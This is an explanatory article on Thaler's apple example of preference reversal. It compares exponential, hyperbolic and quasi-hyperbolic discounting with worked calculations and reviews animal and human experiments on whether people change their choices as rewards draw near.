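# Thaler's apples: one apple today or two tomorrow, and preference reversal under hyperbolic discounting

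## What is the apple example, and what did Thaler measure?

Thaler's apples is an example from behavioural economics that the economist Richard Thaler published in 1981 in *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*. In the example, a person faces two choices. The first is between one apple today and two apples tomorrow. The second is between one apple in a year and two apples in a year and a day. Thaler remarked that the single apple might tempt some people in the first choice, but that no one would take it in the second.

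Both choices offer one more apple for waiting one more day. A person who takes the single apple now, but the two apples next year, is less willing to wait a day starting today than a day starting in a year. The standard economic model of choice over time cannot produce that pair of preferences because it applies the same discount rate at every delay.

Later authors have retold the example with other delays. Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, gives the delays in the distant choice as "one year" and "one year plus one day", and the teaching text *Exponential discounting anomalies* sets out both choices in the same terms. The version with 50 and 51 days comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), which puts "today" in brackets beside the second preference to show that the person holds both preferences at the same moment. Sopher and Sheth (2006),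 in *A Deeper Look at Hyperbolic Discounting*, credit Thaler with a version in which the distant apples are two weeks away. This is a stronger claim than Thaler's because it implies that a delay of only two weeks is enough to make people choose patiently.

Thaler never counted how people chose between the apples, so none of these versions includes such a count. He used the apples to illustrate an intuition, and the data in his article concern money. Rubinstein lists the apple pair under experimental results, which overstates the evidence, though he adds that intuition seems to confirm them. Sopher and Sheth call it a story with some appeal, but suspect that most people would not choose this way.

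### Discounting and Samuelson's model

People discount a reward when they give it less weight because it comes later. They do this for many reasons. The person who promised the apples may forget, or the one waiting may not be hungry tomorrow or may simply want the pleasure now. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" to cover all such reasons and "time preference" for only the last, wanting the same enjoyment sooner.

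A discount function gives the weight that a person now attaches to a reward at each length of delay. Suppose tomorrow's apples get a weight of 0.9. Two of them then count for 1.8 apples today, and the person waits. With a weight of 0.4, they count for 0.8, and the person takes the single apple. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow therefore gives tomorrow's apples a weight below one half, assuming they enjoy the second apple as much as the first. Researchers call the single apple the smaller-sooner option and the pair the larger-later option, and they use the same labels for money, food or anything else that grows with waiting.

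In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson put the weights into one formula. His article ran to five pages, and its main business was how to measure utility, the economist's term for how well off something makes a person; as Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues, choice over time came into it only indirectly. In the notation now usual, a person at time t values a stream of consumption c at

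U = D(0)·u(c now) + D(1)·u(c one period on) + D(2)·u(c two periods on) + ...

where u is the utility of consuming something at the moment of consumption, and D(k) is the weight on a delay of k periods. Samuelson's model fixes the weights as D(k) = 1/(1 + ρ)^k. The single number ρ is the discount rate. At a rate of 10 percent a year the weights run 1, 0.91, 0.83 and so on, and each is the one before it multiplied by the same factor, δ = 1/(1 + ρ). This is exponential discounting, and it is compound interest run backwards.

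Earlier economists had treated patience as a mixture of motives. In 1834, John Rae named the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the habit of self-restraint, the uncertainty of life, and the excitement of a pleasure within reach. Samuelson's formula combines all of these into a single parameter, ρ. Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. He also warned against using the formula as an ideal, denied that utility in his sense had any connection to "any welfare concept", and thought that anyone who hoped to draw ethical judgments about policy from such an exercise deserved the impatience of modern economists. Economists adopted the model anyway, both to describe behaviour and to set a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound-interest formula,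 rather than to experimental evidence. Tjalling Koopmans strengthened its standing in 1960 by deriving it from axioms, although he did not claim that the axioms were realistic.

### The money questionnaire

Thaler asked respondents, most of them students, to imagine that they had won money in a lottery run by their bank and could take it now or wait and collect more later. Each respondent filled in a table of three amounts by three delays, writing in each cell the later payment that would make waiting as attractive as taking the money now. Thaler used four versions of the form, with different amounts and delays, and one version was about fines instead of winnings. All the winnings and fines were hypothetical.

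Bushong (2024) reproduces two rows of the results in *Choice over Time*, a set of university lecture slides. Each cell below gives the median answer, followed by the yearly discount rate it implies.

| Prize now | Sum wanted after three months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $30 (277%) | $60 (139%) | $100 (63%) |
| $250 | $300 (73%) | $350 (34%) | $500 (23%) |

The percentages assume continuous compounding, in which interest accrues at every instant. If A dollars now and B dollars after x years seem equally good, the yearly rate r satisfies A = B·e^(−rx), and so r = ln(B/A)/x. For the first row:

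- three months: ln(30/15)/0.25 = 0.693/0.25 = 2.77, or 277 percent;
- one year: ln(60/15)/1 = 1.386, or 139 percent;
- three years: ln(100/15)/3 = 1.897/3 = 0.632, or 63 percent.

Readers used to yearly compounding will find these figures low for the answers given. Money that doubles in three months grows sixteenfold in a year, which is a rate of 1,500 percent with yearly compounding. The other two answers give 300 and 88 percent. Under either convention, the rate falls as the delay grows, whereas a constant ρ would have given the same percentage in all three cells.

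Each of these rates is also an average from today to the date of payment, so the three-year rate includes the high rates of the first months. The fall is sharper when the three years are split into successive periods. The $15 row then implies 277 percent a year over the first three months, about 92 percent over the next nine months, and about 26 percent over the last two years. Frederick and colleagues do the same calculation for another version of the form, in which the medians for $15 were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. The averages there are 345, 120 and 19 percent, and the rates for the successive periods are 345, 100 and 7.7 percent. The numbers are rough, since both versions asked about $15 and a one-year wait, but the median was $60 in one and $50 in the other.

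Bushong spells out the assumptions behind the arithmetic: respondents weigh the sums as Samuelson's model describes, think of each sum as something they consume when it arrives, and value money in proportion to its amount. The last assumption probably inflates the rates. If $60 is less than four times as good as $15, the weight on next year is higher than 15/60 and the true discount rate is lower than 139 percent. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) explains that choices between money now and money later also depend partly on things other than time preference.

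Before Thaler, the economist Robert Strotz had proposed in 1956 that discounting is steepest close to the present, and the psychologist George Ainslie had reported behaviour consistent with this in pigeons in 1974. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the background paper to his Nobel prize, credits him with the first experimental evidence of hyperbolic discounting in humans. The paper uses that term loosely, for any discounting that is steeper between now and the near future than between two later dates. It notes that many subsequent studies found the patterns he reported.

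### Amounts and fines

The falling rate was one of three findings that the constant-rate model could not explain. The second was that small sums lose value with delay much faster than large ones, whereas Samuelson's model has a single discount rate, ρ, for all amounts. For a wait of one year, the implied rate was 139 percent on $15, 34 percent on $250 and 29 percent on $3,000. In the last case, the median respondent wanted $4,000 in a year in place of $3,000 now.

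The third result is that the implied discount rates were far lower for fines than for winnings. Respondents imagined a traffic ticket that they could pay now or later, and stated how much they would pay if they could put it off for three months, a year or three years. Someone who wants four times the money to wait a year for a prize will offer far less than four times the fine to postpone a ticket by a year. Frederick and colleagues report that in several later studies, a substantial share of people preferred to take a loss immediately and get it over with.

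Thaler later wrote a regular journal column, "Anomalies", about results of this kind, which grew into the book *The Winner's Curse*. In the preface to the updated edition, Thaler and Imas (2025) repeat his original definition that a result is anomalous if economists find it hard to reconcile with stable preferences and rational choice, or can do so only with implausible assumptions. One chapter, which Thaler first wrote with George Loewenstein, is about choosing between now and later.

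Thaler's respondents discounted small gains most steeply, and an apple is a very small gain.

### From the money back to the apples

The questionnaire has a different design from the apple example, so it doesn't test that example with dollars. The apple pair keeps the wait at one day and moves its start by a year, while in the questionnaire every wait starts today and only its length changes. The apple chooser violates what Sopher and Sheth call stationarity, which requires that postponing both options equally leaves today's preference unchanged. Thaler's medians violate what they call linearity, which requires that someone who would accept a given rate of growth for waiting two weeks would also accept it for waiting four. A constant discount rate satisfies both conditions. Drawing a conclusion about stationarity from the money answers requires assuming that each delay carries one fixed weight,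 so that dividing one weight by another gives the rate for a later period, as in the calculations above.

The apple example also implies steeper discounting than Thaler measured. In the version with a one-month delay, the median respondent treated $15 now and $20 in a month as equally good, which puts a weight of 0.75 on money a month away. If weights only fall as delay grows, the weight on tomorrow is at least 0.75. A median respondent who treated apples like dollars would therefore value two apples tomorrow at least as much as one and a half today, and would wait for the second apple. This doesn't contradict Thaler, who said only that some people might take the single apple, and a hungry person may well discount an apple more steeply than a bank prize. The money data support a discount rate that falls with delay, as in the apple example, but not a drop as steep as one half in a day.

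Rubinstein cites a result from Ainslie and the psychologist Nick Haslam that is closer in form to the apple example. A majority of their subjects said that they would rather have a $100 certified cheque at once than a $200 cheque that they could not cash for two years. The same people did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight. Both this result and the apple example are static reversals, in which a person's preferences, all held today, reverse when both options are moved equally far into the future.

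A dynamic reversal occurs when someone changes their choice between the same two dated options as the dates approach. To observe one with apples, a researcher would have to record that someone today prefers two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year, then return in a year and find that the person now prefers the one apple available that day. Frederick and colleagues point out that researchers often demonstrate static reversals and assume dynamic ones. In their example, a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Researchers usually expect that this person, asked again after 30 days, would take the $100. That follows only if the person will weigh a day's delay then in the same way as now, a condition called time invariance. Thaler's article is titled "Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency", but he asked about every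 delay on a single form, so it contains no observation of anyone changing a choice.

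## Why does exponential discounting rule the pattern out, and which discount functions allow it?

Let one apple be worth 1 to a person on the day it arrives, and let two apples be worth v. Exponential discounting multiplies the value of a reward by δ for each day of delay, so two apples tomorrow are worth vδ today. Someone who takes the single apple today must have

1 > vδ.

In the version with 50 and 51 days, one distant apple is worth δ^50 today and two are worth vδ^51. Someone who prefers the two must have

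vδ^51 > δ^50.

Dividing both sides by δ^50 leaves vδ > 1, which contradicts the first inequality. A delay of a year would cancel in the same way, because postponing both options equally multiplies both values by the same number. An exponential discounter must therefore either take one apple in both choices or wait for two in both.

The argument also assumes that an apple is worth the same on every day, before discounting. Someone who skipped breakfast may value an apple more today than on later dates. That person could choose one apple today, prefer two apples in the distant choice, and still discount at a constant rate. The example therefore counts against exponential discounting only if the person expects to be about as hungry on the later dates as today.

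Exponential discounting also gives a strange account of the first choice alone. If v is 2, someone who takes one apple today must have a δ below one half per day. An apple in 50 days is then worth less than (1/2)^50 of an apple today, which is below 10^-15. If each additional apple added the same value, this person would want more than a thousand trillion apples in 50 days in exchange for one now.

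### The hyperbola and the switching delay

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With v = 2 and k = 1.5, the apples compare as follows:

- today, one apple is worth 1, and two apples tomorrow are worth 2/2.5 = 0.8;
- one apple in 50 days is worth 1/76 = 0.013, and two apples in 51 days are worth 2/77.5 = 0.026.

The person takes the single apple today but prefers the pair in the distant choice. The postponement shrinks the two values by different factors, so there is no common factor to cancel. It divides the value of the single apple by 76 but the value of the pair by only 31, since the pair had already lost much of its value over the first day.

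Somewhere between today and day 50 the preference switches. To find the delay at which it does, set the two values equal and solve for t:

1/(1 + kt) = v/(1 + k(t + 1))

1 + kt + k = v + vkt

t* = 1/(v − 1) − 1/k

The person prefers the first apple if it is less than t* days away and prefers to wait for two if it is further away. When k is no greater than v − 1, t* is zero or negative, so the person is willing to wait even today.

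For v = 2 and k = 1.5, t* is one third of a day, or eight hours. With v = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − 1/k, so a larger k raises t* but always leaves it below one day. A hyperbolic discounter who values two apples twice as much as one will therefore always wait for the second apple if the first is at least a day away, however impatient that person is.

A value of 2 for v is probably too high, because the second apple usually gives less pleasure than the first, particularly to someone who eats both at once. In 1930, the American economist Irving Fisher diagrammed consumption in two successive years. As Frederick and colleagues explain, the diagram showed that a person's willingness to trade one year's consumption for the next depends both on time preference and on how much the person already has in each year. Ericson and Laibson (2018) stress in *Intertemporal Choice* that the models discount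 pleasures and pains rather than the goods or payments that bring them. The value of v may therefore be close to 2 for someone who can store the second apple or is feeding a family, but 1.2 for someone who wants a snack.

With v = 1.2, much milder impatience produces the pattern. If k is 0.5, two apples tomorrow are worth 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 today, so the person takes the single apple. The preference switches at a delay of 1/0.2 − 1/0.5 = 3 days. Exponential discounting still can't produce the pattern with a lower v, because the cancellation holds for every v.

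Even the milder hyperbola falls much faster than people's answers about money imply. With k = 0.5, a reward 30 days away has a weight of 1/16, whereas the median answer to Thaler's one-month question implied a weight of 0.75. A hyperbola that fits that answer has a k of about 0.011 per day, and someone with that k would take the single apple only if the second added about 1 percent or less to the pleasure of the first. The hyperbola allows the apple pattern, but a single k is unlikely to fit both a person's impatience for an apple and their patience with money.

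### One drop between now and later

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β between 0 and 1. Two apples tomorrow are worth vβδ today, so the person takes the single apple if vβδ is below 1. In the distant choice both options carry the factor βδ^50. It cancels, as in the exponential case, and the person prefers two apples if vδ is above 1. The apple pattern therefore requires

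βδ < 1/v < δ.

If v = 2, the reversal requires βδ to be below one half and δ to be above one half. Anyone who gives next month much weight must have a δ close to 1, so their β has to be below about one half. If v = 1.2, the threshold 1/v is 0.83, and a β of 0.7 is low enough. With δ = 0.999, two apples tomorrow are worth 1.2 × 0.7 × 0.999 = 0.84 times as much as one apple today, while in the distant choice the two apples are worth about 1.2 times as much as the single apple.

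The two forms differ in how impatience declines with delay. The table shows how much of its value a reward loses when it is delayed by one extra day, depending on when that day begins.

| Extra day of delay | Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Today to tomorrow | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Day 1 to day 2 | 25.0% | 0.1% |
| Day 3 to day 4 | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Day 10 to day 11 | 7.7% | 0.1% |
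| Day 50 to day 51 | 1.9% | 0.1% |

A person with v = 1.2 waits when the extra day reduces a reward's value by less than 16.7 percent. Under hyperbolic discounting, the reduction falls to that level at day 3, the switching delay found above. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter switches as soon as the single apple is no longer available today. The time of that switch depends on how long "now" lasts, which the formula doesn't specify. If "now" lasts a week, both options in the first choice fall within it, and β doesn't affect the choice. Ericson and Laibson list "How soon is 'now'?" among the field's open questions.

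### Ainslie's pigeons

The hyperbola came from experiments on animals. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein gave pigeons two keys that each delivered grain for the first peck after an unpredictable interval. As Ainslie (2015) recounts, the birds divided their pecks between the keys in proportion to how often each one delivered grain. They also pecked in proportion to the size of the deliveries. In 1967 Chung and Herrnstein reported that when grain arrived some time after the successful peck, the birds pecked in inverse proportion to the delay. Psychologists call this regularity the matching law.

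These birds were choosing between two continuing streams of grain. George Ainslie applied the law to a single choice between two rewards and inferred that the value of a reward should also be inversely proportional to its delay. Value is then amount divided by delay, which has the awkward consequence that an immediate reward is infinitely valuable. The formula that most researchers now use comes from James Mazur (1987):

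present value = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the value of the reward if it comes at once and D is the delay. At no delay the reward keeps its full value, and the weight is the 1/(1 + kt) of the apple calculations.

Ainslie's first experiments tested for a consequence of this curve. In each trial, a pigeon could peck a key for an immediate but inferior portion of grain instead of waiting for a better one. Earlier in the trial, it could peck another key whose only effect was to prevent that later peck. A pigeon that discounted exponentially would have no reason to use the earlier key, since it would rank the two portions the same way at both times. Ainslie reports in *Annotated Bibliography*, an account of his early work, that only a minority of the birds learned to use the earlier key, but that their learning was robust. He published the details in 1974.

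Ainslie set out the theory a year later in *Specious Reward* (1975), which reviewed what economists, psychoanalysts and others had written about impulsiveness. Economists had noticed early that people discount the future, but had mostly attributed it to improvidence or a defect of will. Strotz was the exception, and proposed that discounting is steepest close to the present. Ainslie added a specific curve derived from experiments. On this account, a person can give in to a temptation just because the smaller reward has come close, even if they have learned nothing new and their discount function has not changed.

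The pigeons in the 1974 experiment acted as if they expected their preference to change, but the experiment didn't trace the change. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) traced it in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, using six pigeons kept at 80 percent of their normal weight. Pecking the green key gave two seconds of access to grain after a delay of D seconds, while pecking the white key gave four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute whatever the bird did, so choosing the earlier grain didn't bring the next trial forward. The experimenters varied D between 0.01 and 12 seconds over 320 sessions and 11 months.

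This is the apple example with a gap of four seconds instead of a day. If value is amount divided by delay, the portions are equally attractive when 2/D = 4/(D + 4), so preference switches at D = 4 seconds. Mazur's formula puts the switch a little earlier, at 4 − 1/k seconds. All six birds preferred the smaller portion when it was practically immediate, and all six switched to the larger one somewhere between 0.01 and 8 seconds. When D returned to 0.01 seconds, four birds went back to the smaller portion, but two kept choosing the larger one on every trial. A fixed discount curve doesn't explain those two, because both had chosen the smaller portion at the same delays months before.

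Each bird chose once per trial, at a distance the experimenters had set, and could not revise its choice as the grain came nearer. The experiment shows that a bird's preference depends on the distance from which it chooses, as people's preferences are supposed to in the apple example.

### Laibson's golden eggs

The quasi-hyperbolic form was first used to model saving across generations. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied how much a society saves when each generation cares about its descendants but more about itself. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, quote their definition of "perfect altruism", in which a generation weighs itself against the next one as it weighs any later generation against the one after it. In the notation used here, that is β = 1. Phelps and Pollak called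 this a stationary postulate, because a generation that satisfies it ranks streams of consumption in the same order when their timing shifts. A β below 1 represents selfishness that applies equally towards all later generations.

In 1997 the economist David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied the same weights to the successive periods of one person's life. He chose them because they imitate the main property of a hyperbola but are mostly as easy to work with as exponential weights. The hyperbola he wanted to imitate has weights (1 + αt)^(−γ/α), which reduce to Mazur's when α and γ are equal. The extra parameter allows a steep first drop followed by a long, nearly flat stretch. With the values Laibson plotted, the weight is 0.56 after one period and 0.46 after fifty. His quasi-hyperbolic curve, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, gives 0.59 and 0.36.

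In Laibson's model of saving, the consumer wants to save from next year on but knows that when next year comes, they will want to put it off again. The consumer has two assets, one that can be turned into spending money at once and another that takes one period to sell. Money in the slow asset can't be spent today, so deciding whether to sell some of it means choosing between spending next period and spending later. β discounts both equally, so it doesn't affect that choice. The consumer therefore keeps most wealth in the slow asset and leaves only limited cash for the next period.

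The title refers to the goose that laid golden eggs, which yields a lot over time but little to an owner who wants everything immediately. Laibson saw the same property in pensions, houses and businesses that are hard to sell. American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994, and he calculated that over two thirds of it was illiquid. He acknowledged that people also hold such assets for other reasons, such as high expected returns and diversification, so the figure doesn't measure the demand for commitment. The model also implies that easier credit can do harm, since a consumer who can borrow instantly against a house or a pension loses the protection it gave.

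Laibson based his calibration on evidence, reviewed by Ainslie, that people discount a year's delay by at least a third. With δ close to 1, that puts β at two thirds or below. At two thirds, a person takes the single apple only if v is less than 1.5. A β that suits saving from year to year produces the apple pattern for someone who wants a snack, but not for someone who values two apples twice as much as one. Applying this β to apples requires assuming that the drop Laibson placed between one period and the next happens overnight.

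### Ainslie's objection to the quasi-hyperbolic form

Most behavioural economists adopted Laibson's form. Ainslie (2012) argues in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that they chose it more to keep their mathematics tractable than to fit experience, and that they should return to the hyperbola.

His most direct evidence concerns reversals in which even the sooner reward is far away. In research he published with Varda Haendel in 1983, people who preferred $50 after one year to $100 after three often had no such preference when both payments were three years further off. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, β applies to all four payments and cancels. If $100 is worth twice as much as $50, both choices then depend only on whether 2δ² is greater than 1, so they must agree. With t in years, the hyperbola favours the $50 in the first choice whenever k is above 1,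 but never in the second. A defender of β could reply that "now" lasts longer than a year, but then quasi-hyperbolic discounting would no longer explain why anyone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow.

Ainslie also objects to a popular explanation of β. In 2004 McClure and colleagues linked β to emotional arousal, suggesting that people discount steadily until an appetite is aroused and then become much less patient. Ainslie answers that people also procrastinate over dull chores, and that they buy houses against their better judgment over periods much longer than arousal can last. These examples are evidence against arousal as the general cause of impatience. They do not affect Laibson's own case for β, since he had justified it by its convenience and its resemblance to a hyperbola.

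Ainslie's main objection to the quasi-hyperbolic curve concerns self-control. He holds that people resist temptation by treating one choice as a precedent for many, which puts a whole series of larger rewards at stake each time. This works only if the distant rewards add noticeably to the series' present value. Ainslie considers four rewards of 10 units, spaced 10 time units apart, and sets both curves so that the first reward, 10 time units away, is worth 1. On the hyperbola, the four together are worth 2.15, and ten would be worth 3.08. On the exponential part of the quasi-hyperbolic curve, four are worth 1.11 and ten are worth hardly any more.

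Experiments support the effect itself. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) asked students to choose between smaller-sooner and larger-later sums of money on five occasions, several days apart. Many more chose the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at the start than when they expected to choose each time. The same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso (2003) found that rats also chose the larger amount of sugar water more often when one choice determined the outcome of the next three trials.

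But these results don't exclude the quasi-hyperbolic form, because Ainslie's comparison relies on a very steep δ of 0.794 per time unit. Suppose the apple eater, with v = 1.2, β = 0.7 and a δ of practically 1, must make one choice now for three successive days. Single apples on the three days are worth 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4, and pairs, each a day later, are worth 3 × 0.84 = 2.52. This person takes one apple when choosing for today alone but waits when choosing for all three days.

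Ainslie concedes that bundling can work for people who already discount the distant future only slightly, but he objects that the quasi-hyperbolic form has this patience built in. Infants discount steeply, and so do adults when the reward is relief from an unpleasant noise. He therefore regards a banker's low discount rate as something people learn, and thinks the high tail of the hyperbola gives them a reason to learn it. He also accepts that if economists return to the hyperbola, they can no longer derive a single predicted choice from the incentives alone, because each choice then depends on what people expect of their own later choices.

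## Do people change their choice when the day arrives?

The static reversal in the apple example leaves open whether the person will take the single apple when day 50 comes. Testing this takes three choices from the same person:

- today's choice, between one apple today and two tomorrow;
- the advance choice, also made today, between one apple on day 50 and two on day 51;
- the choice on the day, made on day 50 between the same apples as in the advance choice.

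Stationarity means that today's choice agrees with the advance choice. Time invariance means that today's choice agrees with the choice made when the day arrives. Time consistency means that the advance choice agrees with the choice made when the day arrives. Halevy (2015) proves in *Time Consistency* that any two of these conditions imply the third. For the apples, this follows because two choices that both match a third must match each other.

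The person in the apple example violates stationarity, so they must also violate one of the other two conditions. If they take the single apple on day 50, they are as impatient as they were on the first day, but they have dropped their plan. If they wait for two, they have kept their plan, but they are more patient than they were on the first day.

People can have good reasons to treat the same delay differently on different dates. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, imagine a teenage boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks. He may prefer $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because the larger sum would come too late to buy her a present, and still prefer $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26. These preferences give no reason to expect that he will change his mind after 26 weeks.

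### The same people at two dates

Most experiments compare only today's choice with the advance choice, and with money they often find the apple pattern. In Kirby and Herrnstein's (1995) experiments, 34 of 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as the delays to both became shorter. Keren and Roelofsma (1995) used two sums four weeks apart. They found that 82 percent of respondents preferred the smaller sum when it was available at once, but only 37 percent did when it was 26 weeks away. Ainslie and Haslam's cheques are evidence of the same type.

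Halevy collected all three choices from first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He ran the experiment in weekly tutorials that the students had to attend, so waiting for a payment required no extra trip. In week 0 they chose between $100 at once and various sums from $99 to $110 a week later, and also between $100 in four weeks and the same sums in five. Four weeks later they chose again between $100 at once and a sum the week after. Halevy used each set of answers to find the smallest sum for which a student would wait. He repeated the experiment with students who did not know they would choose a second time, and with a gap of five weeks.

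| Answers that matched | Condition met | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | All three | 41 | 22 |
| Today's and on the day | Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| Today's and advance | Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Advance and on the day | Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| None | None | 24 | 16 |

In the first experiment 56 students, or 48 percent, stuck exactly to their advance answer, and in the second 42 percent did. If answers a dollar apart count as equal, the shares rise to 60 and 56 percent.

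In the usual reading of the apple example, a person is impatient whenever the smaller reward is immediate and more patient in advance. Such a person meets only time invariance. Of the 12 students who met only that condition, just three were more patient in advance, and the other nine were less patient. In the second experiment it was five of six.

The week 0 answers poorly predicted which students would change their choice. In the first experiment, 22 students showed the static reversal of the apple example, but eight of them later stuck to their advance answer. Another 25 showed no static reversal but changed their choice, 18 of them towards impatience. Halevy suspects that many of the students who became impatient were short of cash. Of the 37 who became impatient, 18 had at some point chosen $100 immediately over every larger sum offered a week later.

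Read and colleagues followed people by e-mail. In their first experiment, 128 respondents chose between sums of money £1 apart on four consecutive Tuesdays. On the first Tuesday they chose between £20 within a day and £21 in a week, and between three similar pairs further in the future. They chose again as each of those pairs came closer. On the first Tuesday, 47 percent took the smaller sum when it was nearly immediate, against 38 or 39 percent for the later pairs, which is a mild static reversal. But when the later pairs became nearly immediate, 41, 37 and 39 percent took the smaller sum. The advance choices predicted these shares better than the first Tuesday's immediate choice did. Between the first Tuesday and the day itself, respondents switched to the smaller sum 44 times and to the larger sum 42 times.

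In the second experiment, the researchers tried to make the immediate reward more tempting. They had 201 Americans choose between a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five. Three weeks later, they unexpectedly let them choose again. Anyone who wanted the $20 certificate received it within the hour, because the researchers took turns sleeping so that someone could always answer. Nineteen people switched to the smaller certificate and 20 switched to the larger.

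Two earlier experiments had given opposite results. In 1983 Ainslie and Haendel offered 23 patients in a substance abuse programme a sum on Friday or 25 percent more on the following Monday. The patients switched to the Friday payment 26 times and to the Monday payment four times. Sayman and Öncüler (2009) used a similar design with business students, who switched to the smaller reward 29 times and to the larger one 66 times. Read and colleagues suggest that the patients talked to each other about money for the weekend, and the students about returns. The patients could also learn that their first choice did not bind them, so they may have given it little thought.

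### Snacks, work and money

The clearest evidence that people change their minds comes from studies of food. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 people to choose between a piece of fruit and an unhealthy snack, such as chocolate, to eat the following week. The participants could choose again just before eating. Of the 99 who had chosen fruit, 70 took the unhealthy snack instead. Only five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

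This is a dynamic reversal, but the choice differs from the one between one apple and two because both snacks arrive at the same time. Fruit counts as the larger-later option only if its main benefit is better health later. Read and colleagues point out that this is an assumption, which the experiment did not measure.

Work is easier to compare with money, because the same person can put a price on it. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, ran an online experiment over three days. Participants typed strings of characters at various rates of pay, and each day they decided how much to do that day and on each remaining day. All the pay came on the evening of the third day, so it was delayed for decisions made on the first two days and came the same day for decisions made on the third.

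The 80 people in the analysis assigned 14 percent more tasks to future workdays than to the same day. Whether the pay was due that day made a difference of about 1 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Laibson's notation, the estimates of β were 0.70 to 0.79 for work and 0.95 to 1.09 for money.

With the β for work and a δ close to 1, a person would take the single apple today if the second added less than roughly 27 to 43 percent to the pleasure of the first. With the lowest estimate for money, the second apple would have to add less than about 5 percent. A second snack could easily add less than 27 percent, but it would rarely add less than 5 percent.

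In an earlier comparison, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger also found that people changed their plans for work but not for money. Halevy objects that the participants made their advance decisions about work in a laboratory and the later ones online, so the setting had changed as well as the date.

Other studies do not fit a simple division between money and everything else. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, followed 697 Chinese high school students from low-income families and found strong present bias for both money and food. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, analysed 3,666 choices at a college canteen and found no time inconsistency in the healthiness of whole meals. However, diners who declined an offer to commit in advance were present-biased.

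Sprenger (2015), in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, lists three assumptions that researchers need before choices about money can reveal time preference. People must ignore their chances to borrow and lend, leave the rest of their spending unchanged, and regard later payments as just as reliable and easy to collect as immediate ones. Borrowing alone can hide a great deal of impatience. Someone who can borrow at 2 percent a month and is offered $100 today or $110 in a month does best to take the $110, and to borrow if they want to spend today.

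This may explain why poorer students show present bias for money. People with no savings or credit may have to wait for the payment before buying food, so for them money works much like food. The apple example needs a similar assumption, because anyone who can buy an apple nearby can eat one today and still collect two tomorrow. The example works best for someone who is hungry and has no other apple within reach.

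### Are 50 and 51 days simply similar?

Rubinstein proposes that people often choose without discounting. They first check whether one option is both larger and sooner. If neither is, they check whether the options are similar in amount or delay, ignore the similar one, and decide by the other. If that doesn't settle the choice, they use another rule. On this account, 50 and 51 days are so similar that the person compares only the number of apples and picks two. Today and tomorrow seem different, as do one apple and two, so the choice depends on the other rule, which may favour eating now.

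To separate this idea from hyperbolic discounting, Rubinstein put one of two questions to each of 456 students in 2002:

- Would you prefer $467.00 on 17 June 2004 or $607.07 on 17 June 2005?
- Would you prefer $467.00 on 16 June 2005 or $467.39 on 17 June 2005?

In the question about a year's wait, 55 percent chose to wait. In the question about a day's wait, 54 percent chose not to.

Hyperbolic discounting cannot explain why one person would give both answers. Someone who won't wait a day in June 2005 for an extra 39 cents should be even less willing to do so on any earlier day, because impatience is greater closer to the present. They should therefore refuse 39 cents a day for all 365 days of the preceding year, a total of $142.35, so they should also refuse the $140.07 offered for waiting the whole year. Exponential discounting fails for the same reason. Rubinstein's explanation is that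 people ignore the 39 cents because $467.00 and $467.39 look alike, and so choose the earlier date.

Each student answered only one question, so the experiment compares groups. Under hyperbolic discounting, no more than 46 percent should have waited the year, and random answers would produce a contrary result as strong as the observed one about 3 percent of the time. In a later experiment, 84 students each answered two questions about taking delivery of a stereo. Almost a quarter refused a $2 discount for a one-day delay 60 days ahead but accepted $120 for a 60-day delay starting the next day, which again contradicts hyperbolic discounting.

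Similarity explains the static apple pattern, but it still has the problem that Read and colleagues found. On day 50 the options are again "today" and "tomorrow", so a person who follows the same procedure should often switch to the single apple. Rubinstein also gives no rule for when two delays count as similar, so his account can't predict when the person will switch.

### A steeper rate for one apple than for two

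The argument against exponential discounting used the same δ for one apple and for two. But Thaler's respondents discounted small sums more steeply than large ones, and if people do the same with apples, exponential discounting can produce the pattern. Suppose two apples are worth 1.2 times as much as one, and each day of delay reduces the value of a single apple by 21 percent and the value of a pair by 20 percent. Two apples tomorrow are then worth 1.2 × 0.80 = 0.96 times as much as one today, so the person takes one today. But the small difference in rates accumulates, so two apples in 51 days are worth 1.8 times as much as one in 50 days.

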